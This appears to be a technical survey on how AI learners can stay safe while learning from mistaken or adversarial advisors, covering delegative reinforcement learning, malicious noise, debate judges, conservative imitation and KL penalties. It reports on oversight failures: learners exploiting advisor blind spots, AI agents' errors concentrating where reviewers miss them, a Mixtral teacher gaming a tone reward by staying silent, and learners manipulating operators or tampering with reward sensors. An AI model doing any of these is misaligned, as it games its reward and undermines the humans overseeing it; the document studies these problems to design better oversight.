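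Kosoy's 2018 extension to Markov decision processes is less restrictive because it assumes that hidden harm depends only on which states the learner visits. It compares the share of time the learner spends in each state with the advisor's share, and takes the largest ratio. If the advisor's expected hidden cost per step is at most b, the learner's is at most b times this ratio. The learner therefore looks for the policy that maximises

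expected reward per step − b × largest ratio.

This deals with the three unusual actions. If they lead to a state where the advisor would spend a billionth of its time, a learner with a largest ratio of 1,000 can spend at most a millionth of its time there. The learner can still take any number of unusual actions, as long as they don't lead too often to states the advisor rarely visits.

Kosoy hoped that a version for learners that don't yet know the environment or the advisor would remove the requirement that the advisor never make a fatal error. The regret bound would then include an extra term proportional to the advisor's own rate of falling into traps. An advisor with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one over a million steps. Limiting how far the learner departs from such an advisor cannot, by itself, guarantee a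 lower risk.

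## Errors fall where they do most harm

A bank clerk might check payments carefully for years, yet approve any request that appears to come from the chief executive. Most such requests are genuine, so this weakness does little harm until a fraudster discovers it and makes every fraudulent request take that form. A designer who assumes an adversarial advisor is preparing for this situation, in which errors fall wherever they do the most damage.

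The clerk in this example is honest but deceived. An advisor might also take a bribe, or someone might steal the advisor's account and answer in their place. But the case for the model doesn't depend on crime, because a learner can exploit an advisor's weaknesses without intending to deceive. Suppose a learner generates plans and carries out the one its advisor rates highest. One plan in 10,000 is dangerous in a way that the advisor mistakes for brilliance, so it gets the top rating. If the learner picked a plan at random, it would choose a dangerous one once in 10,000 times. If it picks the highest rated of 10,000 plans, it chooses a dangerous one 63% of the time, and with 100,000 plans it almost always does, even though the advisor's judgement is no worse.

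*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research under human review, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble the ones people make.

### Choosing the situations or choosing the answers

The fraudster chooses which requests the clerk sees, but the clerk still answers sincerely. Someone who steals the clerk's account controls the answers. The damage an adversary can do by choosing situations depends on how the advisor errs, as the table shows.

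| Advisor | Error rate in random situations | Error rate if an adversary chooses the situations |
|---|---|---|
| Slips 1% of the time in every situation | 1% | 1% |
| Holds a false belief about 1% of situations | 1% | 100% |
| Gives whatever answers an adversary chooses | up to 100% | up to 100% |

Plaut and colleagues assume an honest advisor but allow an adversary to choose the situations. Choosing the situations is as effective as controlling the advisor's answers if the advisor's errors come from a false belief, but it gains the adversary nothing if the errors are random slips.

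### Why no learner is safe with an unrestricted liar

Kosoy describes two trap environments. In the first, action a is safe and action b is fatal, and in the second the reverse is true. Suppose the learner can ask any number of questions before it acts.

1. In environment 1, an honest advisor answers every question truthfully.
2. In environment 2, a liar gives the answers that the honest advisor would give in environment 1.
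3. The learner has no information at the start, so it chooses its first question in the same way in both environments. It gets the same answer, so it also chooses its second question in the same way, and so on. The whole conversation is equally likely in both.
4. The learner therefore has the same probability q of taking action a first in both environments. As it would without an advisor, it has at least an even chance of entering the trap in one of them.

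The proof also covers delegation. The liar takes whatever action the honest advisor would take in environment 1, and q becomes the chance that a is the first action to take effect, whoever chose it. Adding an idle action doesn't help much. A learner that idles forever is safe but gets no reward. One that eventually acts has the same chance of choosing a in both environments, so it can't succeed more than half the time in both.

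A learner with prior knowledge can do better. If the designer is 99% sure that the learner is in environment 1, the learner can take action a and accept a 1% risk, but it could have done so without an advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point that when environments look alike until it is too late, prior knowledge "caps the utility you can guarantee to obtain". An advisor who can lie without restriction can't raise that cap.

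### When an adversary controls a fraction of the answers

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li use the same kind of proof for a weaker adversary. Each time the learner asks for an example, the adversary has a fixed probability β of supplying it. The adversary knows the truth and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li argue that even when errors are rare, faulty equipment can corrupt data in highly unpredictable ways, so a designer has little reason to assume that the errors follow a regular pattern.

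Suppose a learner asks a guide for specimens of edible mushrooms. In world 1, 90% of edible mushrooms are brown and 10% are red, while yellow ones are poisonous. World 2 is the same with red and yellow swapped. When the adversary supplies the specimen, it is yellow in world 1 and red in world 2. The learner sees each colour with the following probability:

| Colour | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
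| Brown | 0.9 × (1 − β) | 0.9 × (1 − β) |
| Red | 0.1 × (1 − β) | β |
| Yellow | β | 0.1 × (1 − β) |

The two columns are identical when β = 0.1 × (1 − β), which gives β = 1/11, or about 9%. At that rate, no number of specimens can show the learner whether the red mushrooms or the yellow ones are poisonous. The adversary can use the same method when the learner asks for poisonous specimens. In general, a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can succeed only if

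β < ε/(1 + ε).

In Kearns and Li's error model, learning a rule that is 90% accurate requires an error rate below about 10% in the examples. They also show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples works if the error rate β is below ε/4, where ε is the inaccuracy allowed in the learned rule, so the limit is right to within a factor of about four.

Angluin and Laird's learner can reach any accuracy, given enough examples, when fewer than half the labels are wrong at random. More examples don't help against malicious errors, and β, the adversary's share of the examples, has to be about as low as the error rate the designer will accept. If the learner may misidentify only one mushroom in a million, the adversary may supply at most about one specimen in a million.

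In Kearns and Li's malicious noise model, the adversary controls a randomly chosen set of examples. In the harsher nasty noise model, the adversary sees all the data and then picks which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* and find that nasty noise is essentially no harder for fast algorithms that must work on any distribution of examples. If the distribution is fixed, however, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that fast algorithms for some problems can tolerate, say, 1,000 times as much malicious noise as nasty noise.

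The difference is crucial for a learner that repeats each question before a dangerous action. Suppose the adversary controls 1% of the answers, and the learner takes the majority of 23 answers. If chance decides which answers the adversary controls, the adversary gets the 12 it needs about once in 10¹⁸ decisions. Over 100 decisions, the learner receives 2,300 answers, 23 of which the adversary controls. If the adversary can choose which ones, it can put 12 lies into a single decision and make the learner take a fatal action. Repeating each question more times doesn't help, because the number of lies grows with the number of answers.

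A fixed limit of k lies in total is much more useful. The learner can repeat each question until one answer has come up k + 1 times. Lies alone can't reach that number, so if the honest answers are always right, the learner is never wrong. For n decisions it needs at most

n(k + 1) + k

answers, which is 60,005 for 10,000 decisions and five lies. This limit might suit a communication channel that an attacker occasionally breaks into. It doesn't suit an advisor with a false belief, whose errors have no such limit.

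### Learning from corrupted demonstrations and preferences

Recent methods for learning from people make similar assumptions. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, consider a learner that imitates an expert from recorded demonstrations, a constant fraction of which may be arbitrary. Their method is based on splitting the data into groups, averaging within each group and taking the median of the averages. A corrupted demonstration can spoil only its own group. If 1% of the demonstrations are corrupted and each group has fewer than 50 members, most groups must be clean. Liu and colleagues prove that the method needs nearly as few demonstrations as ordinary imitation with clean data.

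The damage also depends on how well the honest data cover the relevant behaviour. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker alter a fraction ε of the recorded preferences from which several agents learn to play a game. The amount an agent could still gain by changing its strategy alone is nearly proportional to ε if the data cover everything well, but proportional to √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single player might depart from it. Ignoring constant factors, corrupting 1% of the data leaves a possible gain of about 1% with the broader coverage and 10% with the narrower.

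A learner that focuses on rare disasters is more vulnerable still. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a learner by its average result in the worst fraction α of its runs. After each of K runs, a person says whether the run was better than a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees the answer may reverse it, up to C times in all. The main terms in the bound on total regret are

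(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how strongly people's answers depend on it. If the learner counts only its worst 1% of runs instead of all of them, the first term grows by a factor of 10, and the second, which is the cost of the reversed answers, by a factor of 100. An error about the runs that matter most has up to 1/α times its usual weight.

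If C stays fixed, the average regret per run shrinks towards zero as K grows. If the adversary can reverse 1% of all answers, the second term adds 0.01 × d/(κα) to the average regret, however long the learner trains. With α = 1%, this term equals d/κ, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Ni and Lai's method limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar kinds of behaviour, where a single false answer could change the learner's estimates most. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently had lower regret than the same method without weights.

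None of these results shows that delegation is safe. Liu and Nika's learners learn from stored data, and Ni and Lai's learner starts each run afresh, so a false answer can mislead them but can't trap them while they learn.

### Several advisors with an honest majority

An adversary who has bribed one advisor may not have bribed the others, so a designer can ask several people. If the honest advisors always answer correctly, the majority is right as long as the adversary controls fewer than half of the advisors. If the adversary controls exactly half, the impossibility proof applies again. Suppose five advisors say that a is safe and five say that b is. The learner sees the same votes whether it is in environment 1, where the first group is honest, or in environment 2, where the second group is honest.

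Honest advisors also slip, which makes liars more powerful. If 15 honest advisors each choose the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. If an adversary controls four of the 15, four slips among the other 11 are enough to make the majority wrong, which happens 1.9% of the time. The learner can fix this by asking each advisor 15 times and counting that advisor's most common answer as one vote. This removes nearly all the slips, so the honest advisors outvote the liars and the risk of a wrong majority falls below one in a trillion.

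This works only with reported advice, because a learner that delegates to one of the 15 at random has a 27% chance of picking a liar each time. It also fails if the adversary can deceive most of the advisors at once, for instance with a single forged document, or if most of them share a false belief for some other reason. Replacing the people with AI advisors could make such shared errors more likely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

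### An advisor who is reliable until corrupted

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* limits when an advisor can go wrong rather than how often. It assumes the advisor is reliable until an event that a good policy could delay for a long time, such as manipulation by the learner.

Until then, the advisor treats the event as a trap and is very unlikely to take an action that leads to it. The learner can discover this by watching the advisor. For example, if an operator never lets the learner edit the operator's messages, the learner has evidence that doing so is dangerous.

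*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* adapts the idea to an advisor who is sane only in a set of uncorrupted states and never takes an action that leads out of them. In the corrupted states, the rewards the learner sees may also be false, for instance because someone has tampered with the sensor that measures them.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to these advisors because it assumes an advisor who lies from the start. An advisor who is honest at first behaves differently in the two environments, and the learner can use that difference before any corruption occurs. This only helps if the learner's own actions can prevent the corruption, which is plausible when the learner would be the one manipulating the advisor, but not when an outsider will offer a bribe whatever the learner does.

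A reader of the 2017 post also thought the definition of an avoidable event was too loose. As the reader interpreted it, being hit in the face by a brick in the second round could count as avoidable even if it always happened, provided it did no lasting harm. The condition would then restrict only events that do lasting harm.

### Mistaken and adversarial experts

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared honest mistakes with deception in simulations. The learner had to find the best of 50 actions, and knew that it was in one of 500 possible worlds. It first studied outcomes from an expert without seeing the expert's actions. It assumed that the expert always took the best action, but only a fraction s of the outcomes came from that action. If the expert was mistaken, the rest came from the other actions at random. If the expert was adversarial, the rest imitated a false world whose best action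 would do as badly as possible in the true world.

When s was low, the learner did no better or worse with the mistaken expert than without an expert, and as s rose, its average regret per step fell towards zero. With the adversarial expert, a low s pushed regret above the level of an uninformed learner, but when s was high enough, the learner still found the best action.

A simplified example shows why the learner can become "confidently wrong". Suppose the best action produces a gain 60% of the time in the true world and 40% of the time in the false one, and a loss the rest of the time. If 400 of 1,000 outcomes are truthful and the rest imitate the false world, the learner sees about 480 gains and 520 losses. Each loss multiplies the odds of the false world against the true one by 1.5, and each gain divides them by 1.5. The 40 extra losses therefore multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about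 11 million. Random mistakes are less dangerous because they don't all point to the same false world. In this example the learner goes wrong if fewer than half the outcomes are truthful, but the threshold depends on the worlds.

In another experiment, the expert chose at random half the time. A learner that estimated the expert's reliability came to rely on its own experience, while one that trusted the expert continued to have high regret. But a learner can't use its own experience to check an advisor's warning about a fatal action.

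### A fallible judge in a debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too complex for a person to check in full, and a human judge helps decide who wins. The judge only gives advice, but the debaters influence which questions the judge sees.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the judge may need to check only a small part of a long task. One debater, A, carries out the task and lists every step. The other, B, can challenge one step, and people judge only that one. In the paper's model, each yes-or-no question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and every answer is an independent draw. For example, A might be reviewing research on caffeine and learning and predict that three quarters of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw. If B objects, people answer the question, and A wins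 if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

The number of human answers the protocol needs depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's judgement, not on the length of the task. If changing every probability by at most x changes the probability of the final result by less than Kx, the protocol needs on the order of K² answers. With the paper's constants, that is about 20 million answers for K = 1, so the protocol matters more as a principle than as a practical procedure.

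This model allows errors on every question, but only random ones. It defines the correct result as the one the full task would give if people answered every question in it. So if most people are wrong about a step, A can win by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate wrong answers on a limited set of questions, either random or arbitrary.

Geoffrey Irving returned to this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and change the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice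 can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors Bob could choose.

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's argument that a bridge is safe depends on one question that accounts for 0.5% of the total. Bob can rewrite that answer and win. If Alice has three arguments, each sufficient and each dependent on a different question of that size, Bob can defeat only two of them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) relies on similar robustness. It proves that a person can efficiently check a single AI system's work, without an opposing debater, if a small fraction of wrong answers wouldn't change the result.

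The fraction ε depends on the distribution of questions, which debaters can change. People might be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but if trained debaters take half their questions from that 0.1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Designers can observe the questions that trained debaters actually ask and measure ε on those, but the limit on errors is still an assumption. A commenter asked how anyone could verify that limit when there is often no correct answer to compare with. Someone replied that larger teams of experts with more time could give more accurate answers. They also suggested raising ε until debate stopped being useful for the task and then lowering it slightly, but acknowledged that this would mean choosing ε for competitiveness instead of safety.

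## The learner need only do no worse than its advisor

A hospital that lets a surgeon operate unsupervised has already accepted the surgeon's chance of a fatal mistake. If a learner takes over some of the surgeon's decisions, the hospital may only need to know how much risk the learner adds. An advisor-relative guarantee limits that added risk. It compares the learner with its advisor instead of the best possible policy, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether the advisor's errors come from slips or false beliefs, or whether the advisor errs less often when more is at stake. Cohen asked Kosoy for such a guarantee, and Cohen and his co-authors have proved several for their own learners.

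### An imitator that underestimates every action

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that only tries to act as its advisor would. Each of its hypotheses is a possible policy for the advisor, with a prior weight that measures how plausible it is at the start. The list can be infinite (every program that runs within some time limit, for example), but it must include the advisor's true policy. At each step, the learner works as follows:

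1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the actions it has seen the advisor take, and ranks the hypotheses.
2. It shortlists a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the hypotheses disagree. The learner delegates with the remaining probability.

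In Kosoy's two-hypothesis example, the advisor idles 94% of the time and otherwise takes the good action, which is a under hypothesis 1 and b under hypothesis 2. The lowest probability either hypothesis gives is 94% for idling and zero for both a and b, so an imitator with this advisor idles on its own 94% of the time and delegates the other 6%. It drops hypothesis 2 once it sees the advisor take a, which takes about 17 delegations on average, as it did for Kosoy's learner. After that, Kosoy's learner takes a every time, whereas the imitator takes it 6% of the time and idles the rest, as its advisor does.

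In return, the imitator can cope with an advisor who isn't perfectly safe. A one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal action was enough to defeat Kosoy's safety check, but the imitator copies that probability, so it takes a or b unsupervised only one time in a billion each.

The learner also delegates less and less. Let θ be the probability that it delegates at a given step, n the number of actions and w the prior weight of the advisor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

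s = n × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

This forces θ towards zero, but possibly very slowly. The expected number of delegations over t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, s is 504 million, so the bound allows the learner to delegate at each of the first 504 million steps. In a run of a trillion steps, the bound is about 8% of the steps.

All the safety results assume that the true policy stays on the shortlist. The probability that it ever drops off is at most α/w, which is 10% in this example. Cutting α to 0.0001 lowers this bound to 0.1% but multiplies s by a million. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α sensibly, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice for estimating it.

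In practice the learner may do much better than the bound. In a simulation, the advisor worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The learner considered about half a million policies. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it delegated about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. If the policies start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the number of delegations.

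### How much risk the imitator adds

As long as the true policy stays on the shortlist, the learner takes an action on its own no more often than the advisor would. It also delegates with probability θ, and the advisor may then take the same action. Together these give

learner's chance of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × advisor's chance.

The learner is therefore at most twice as likely as the advisor to take any given action. If a single action can be fatal, and the advisor takes it with probability at most p in every situation, the learner takes it with probability at most 2p per step. The table applies this bound to the advisors from the first section over 100 steps. The last column leaves out the risk that the true policy drops off the shortlist.

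| Advisor | Fatal, per step | Advisor's risk over 100 steps | Imitator's risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann (β = 0.1) | 0.0024% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| Boundedly suboptimal, worst case | 0.48% | 38% | 62% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.03) | 1% | 63% | 87% |

The imitator is also unlikely to take a short series of unusual actions. If the advisor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each of three such actions, whatever has happened before, the imitator takes all three in a row at most 8 times in a billion, while a quantilizer could take them with certainty.

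The difficulty comes from harm that depends on many actions. Suppose an advisor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between actions a and b, and a disaster happens if at least 90 of 100 actions are a. The advisor's chance of causing the disaster is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. If the shortlist always includes a policy that never takes b, the imitator takes action a on its own half the time and delegates to the advisor the other half, so each action has a 75% chance of being a. The imitator's chance of disaster could then be as high as one in 7,300.

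The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers every event that could happen within t steps, including events like this one. If the advisor acting alone would cause the event with probability P, and the learner causes it with probability p while the true policy is on the shortlist, then their proof shows that

P ≥ p × e^(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

A small P therefore forces p to be small too. To find out when the bound on the learner's chance falls below 1, we can set p = 1. With t = 100 and s = 504 million, t²s is 5.04 × 10¹² and its cube root is about 17,146. The advisor's chance therefore has to be below

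e^(−17,146) ≈ 10^(−7,446).

The bound guarantees that the learner's chance is below 1% only if the advisor's is below about 10^(−34,600). More prior knowledge hardly helps. If a long apprenticeship raised the true policy's weight w from 0.1 to 0.9, the advisor's chance would still have to be below about 10^(−4,000) for the bound to be informative.

For a run this short, the theorem gives a weaker bound than simple multiplication. The ratio of the learner's chance to the advisor's grows by a factor of at most 2 per step, so over 100 steps it can't exceed 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Multiplication therefore gives a bound below 1 on the learner's chance whenever the advisor's is below about 10^(−30). With these values of w and α, the theorem improves on multiplication only after about 1.5 billion steps. The theorem's bound is so loose partly because the limit on delegation holds only on average over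 all runs, and an improbable event might occur in the runs where the learner's hypotheses disagree for unusually long.

The theorem is useful as a statement about what is possible. For a fixed number of steps, the learner's chance of causing an event tends to zero as the advisor's does, and it is exactly zero if the advisor's is. The designer doesn't have to know which events are dangerous. The environment never needs to reset and can depend on everything that has happened, which earlier proofs about imitation didn't allow. Those proofs also assumed a limit on how bad any outcome could be. Cohen and colleagues object that people keep devastating events very rare, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

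The theorem also requires the advisor and the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. An advisor who pays less attention once the learner handles most of the work would violate this condition.

### A planner that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a guarantee for a learner that, unlike an imitator, can improve on its advisor because it plans for reward. The learner has hypotheses about how the environment works. It keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a fraction β of its total belief, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward under these hypotheses is highest. It delegates to the advisor if the advisor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or if every plan might earn nothing.

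They prove that this learner probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. For almost any event, the learner has a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Nothing the learner sees before the event can count against that hypothesis, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true hypothesis's weight. If β is high enough, the learner always takes the hypothesis into account. A plan that causes the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the learner picks another plan or delegates.

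The chance that the learner causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is now the prior weight of the true environment. With c = 0.01 and w = 0.1, lowering this bound to 1% requires β = 99.999%.

The advisor can still cause the event, and the learner is then free to repeat it. Suppose an advisor accidentally opens the wrong valve when the pipe is empty. The learner sees that nothing bad follows and may open the valve when the pipe is full. That would still be a new event, but its description is longer, so c may be smaller and the learner may need a higher β to avoid it. An epsilon-greedy advisor would eventually set a precedent for every action.

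In the long run, the learner's policy earns at least as much as the advisor's, and the probability of delegating tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the learner does better than the advisor. The advisor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, earning 1 for heads and one half for tails, and the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But they prove no bound on how long this takes, and computing the worst case over so many hypotheses is impractical.

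### Staying close to a learned imitation

Developers of language models already use a practical version of the same idea. They first train a model to predict human text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(learner's probability / original model's probability)

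over the things the learner does. If the learner always does something that the original model does with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the learner's probabilities and the advisor's, while a KL limit applies to the average logarithm of the ratio.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a learner close to its original model can fail as a safeguard because the original model only imitates people. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitation presses it one time in a million because its data can't rule that out. A learner that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. If the learner's divergence from the imitation is limited to 14, it can press the button every time, since doing so gives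 a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

Their main theorem shows that this problem is hard to avoid with an ideal Bayesian imitation. For every hypothesis about the person, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the person will single-mindedly pursue the learner's reward. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No data from before the event can distinguish them. After the event, the learner can therefore pursue its reward without restraint while adding only about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitation, however long the run.

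This argument uses the same kind of hypothesis as Cohen and Hutter's proof about the pessimistic planner. The planner has to avoid new events because it can't rule out that they are disastrous. A learner that stays close to an imitation of a person can instead exploit new events, because the imitation has to assign some probability to the person behaving strangely after them.

More data doesn't help much. As more events become familiar, the simplest new event takes longer to describe, but the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

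Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a limit of 10, it did so less reliably. A policy with a limit of 10 can do for certain what the original model does about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence.

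Another language model, used to compare the transcripts, chose the original model's over the 20-limit teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-limit teacher's 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit didn't make silence less frequent, even though it lowered the divergence per word. The experiment shows that a learner can switch an imitation of people to simple behaviour they would rarely show, with only a small divergence from the imitation. It doesn't test another step of the argument, that policies earning nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions.

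The paper's solution is to measure divergence from the conservative imitator of 2022 instead of from an ordinary imitation. If the true policy is on the shortlist, the conservative imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the advisor does. Any learner within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the advisor. In the button example, the conservative imitator gives the button a probability of zero, so the learner cannot press it under any KL limit. The learner has to ask for help whenever the imitator leaves it no permissible action. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the shortlist, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

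Even a perfect copy of the advisor is a poor reference if the advisor makes slips. If the advisor takes a fatal action 1% of the time, a learner that chooses this action with certainty adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to its KL divergence from the advisor. A learner with a KL limit of 10 could therefore take the action deliberately. The advisor-relative guarantee is strong for actions the advisor never takes, but a KL limit can allow the learner to choose actions that the advisor takes only rarely and by accident.

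### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, each step has a chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these chances. The learner has no prior over hypotheses, never sees the risks, and learns only from the advisor's answers. Its regret is the advisor's chance of surviving the run minus its own.

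The learner can't ask about every situation, so it needs some way to apply an answer to others. Plaut and colleagues represent each situation as a point in n-dimensional space and assume local generalization: the advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the advisor's action in situation x, then using the action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

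L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, a better representation would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps at which a learner asks its advisor for help tends to zero, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly doesn't survive, even though the advisor certainly would.

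Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has an average risk of one in 40,000, which peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges, so the safe action can differ between neighbouring sections without violating local generalization with L = 1. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has no information about at least 9,000 sections, and in those it is wrong half the time. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

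The advisor in this proof follows a policy with no overall pattern. The positive results therefore assume that the learner knows a class of candidate policies that contains the advisor's and isn't too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of situations in which the candidates can produce every possible combination of two actions. A finite d is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must meet a stricter condition.

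The 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The ordinary method predicts the advisor's action.
2. The learner looks for the nearest stored situation in which the advisor gave that same action.
3. If it is within a distance r, the learner takes the predicted action. It also asks the advisor at random on some of these steps and uses the answers to improve its predictions.
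4. If it is further away, the learner asks, copies the answer and stores it.

The added risk is at most the number of wrong predictions times the harm each can do. With five dimensions and a million steps, the algorithm sets r to 0.1 and requests advice at about 316,000 randomly chosen steps, ignoring constants. A method that received the advisor's answer at every step would make only a few mistakes, and their number would grow with d and the logarithm of the number of steps. This algorithm receives about a third of the answers, so it makes about three times as many mistakes, or 3.2 if we count "a few" as one. Each adds a risk of at most L × r, or 0.1 with L = 1, because the advisor gave the same action in a situation within distance r. The total added risk is therefore at most about 0.32. Covering a five-dimensional space at intervals of 0.1 takes up to 10⁵, or 100,000, more requests.

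In general, over T steps the algorithm queries the advisor about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times and adds a risk of about T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows these rates without constants.

| Dimensions | Requests in a million steps | Added risk | Steps until the added risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.32 | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.72 | 10⁸⁴ |

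The missing factors weaken the result further. The risk bound includes a factor of d × ln T, which is at least 13.8 at a million steps. In five dimensions with L = d = 1, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until about 10²⁰ steps. The 2024 algorithm has similar rates, with about 534,000 requests and an added risk of 0.28 in the same case. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of requests is barely sublinear when there are many dimensions, and suggest giving the learner a set of past examples at the start. Liaw and Plaut's method, which uses no advisor, also depends exponentially on the number of dimensions, so they consider their bound most meaningful when there are few.

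The 2024 model compares the learner and the advisor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not penalize a learner for getting into a position where even the advisor would probably fail. The 2025 paper fixes this by comparing the total reward from two separate runs with the same starting point, one by the learner and one by the advisor.

The proof needs no new algorithm. The learner never sees the risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues use one such definition to limit how far the learner's situations drift from those the advisor would have reached. The total reward lost is about T times the added risk, or 316,000 steps' worth in the five-dimensional example. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, their result covers infinitely many situations, but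 it only requires the learner to approach its advisor's performance, whereas Kosoy's learner approaches the best possible policy if its advisor is sane.

### What random slips would break

In both papers the advisor's policy is fixed and deterministic. The advisor may be wrong, but it always gives the same answer in the same situation. This excludes epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann advisors, which both choose at random.

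Random slips by the advisor would first affect the learning method. The strong bound on wrong predictions depends on realizability, which here means that one candidate policy matches every answer the advisor gives. The simplest method discards any candidate that disagrees with an answer, so a single slip would eliminate the true policy. The standard bounds for more forgiving methods allow about √T mistakes in T steps, or 1,000 in a million, even if the learner asks every time. At a risk of up to 0.1 per mistake, the bound on the added risk would be 100, which is meaningless for a probability. Reducing it to 1% would require r = 0.00001, and covering five dimensions at that spacing would take 10²⁵ requests.

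This would matter much less if every mistake were recoverable. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers a learner that answers questions after seeing how a demonstrator answered earlier ones. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the learner's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about

√(reward the demonstrator loses × ln(number of candidate reward functions)).

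If the demonstrator loses 1% of the available reward over a million questions and the learner has 1,000 candidates, this is about 260 questions' worth of reward, ignoring constants. A student would hardly notice that loss, but in medicine a single one of those errors could kill a patient.

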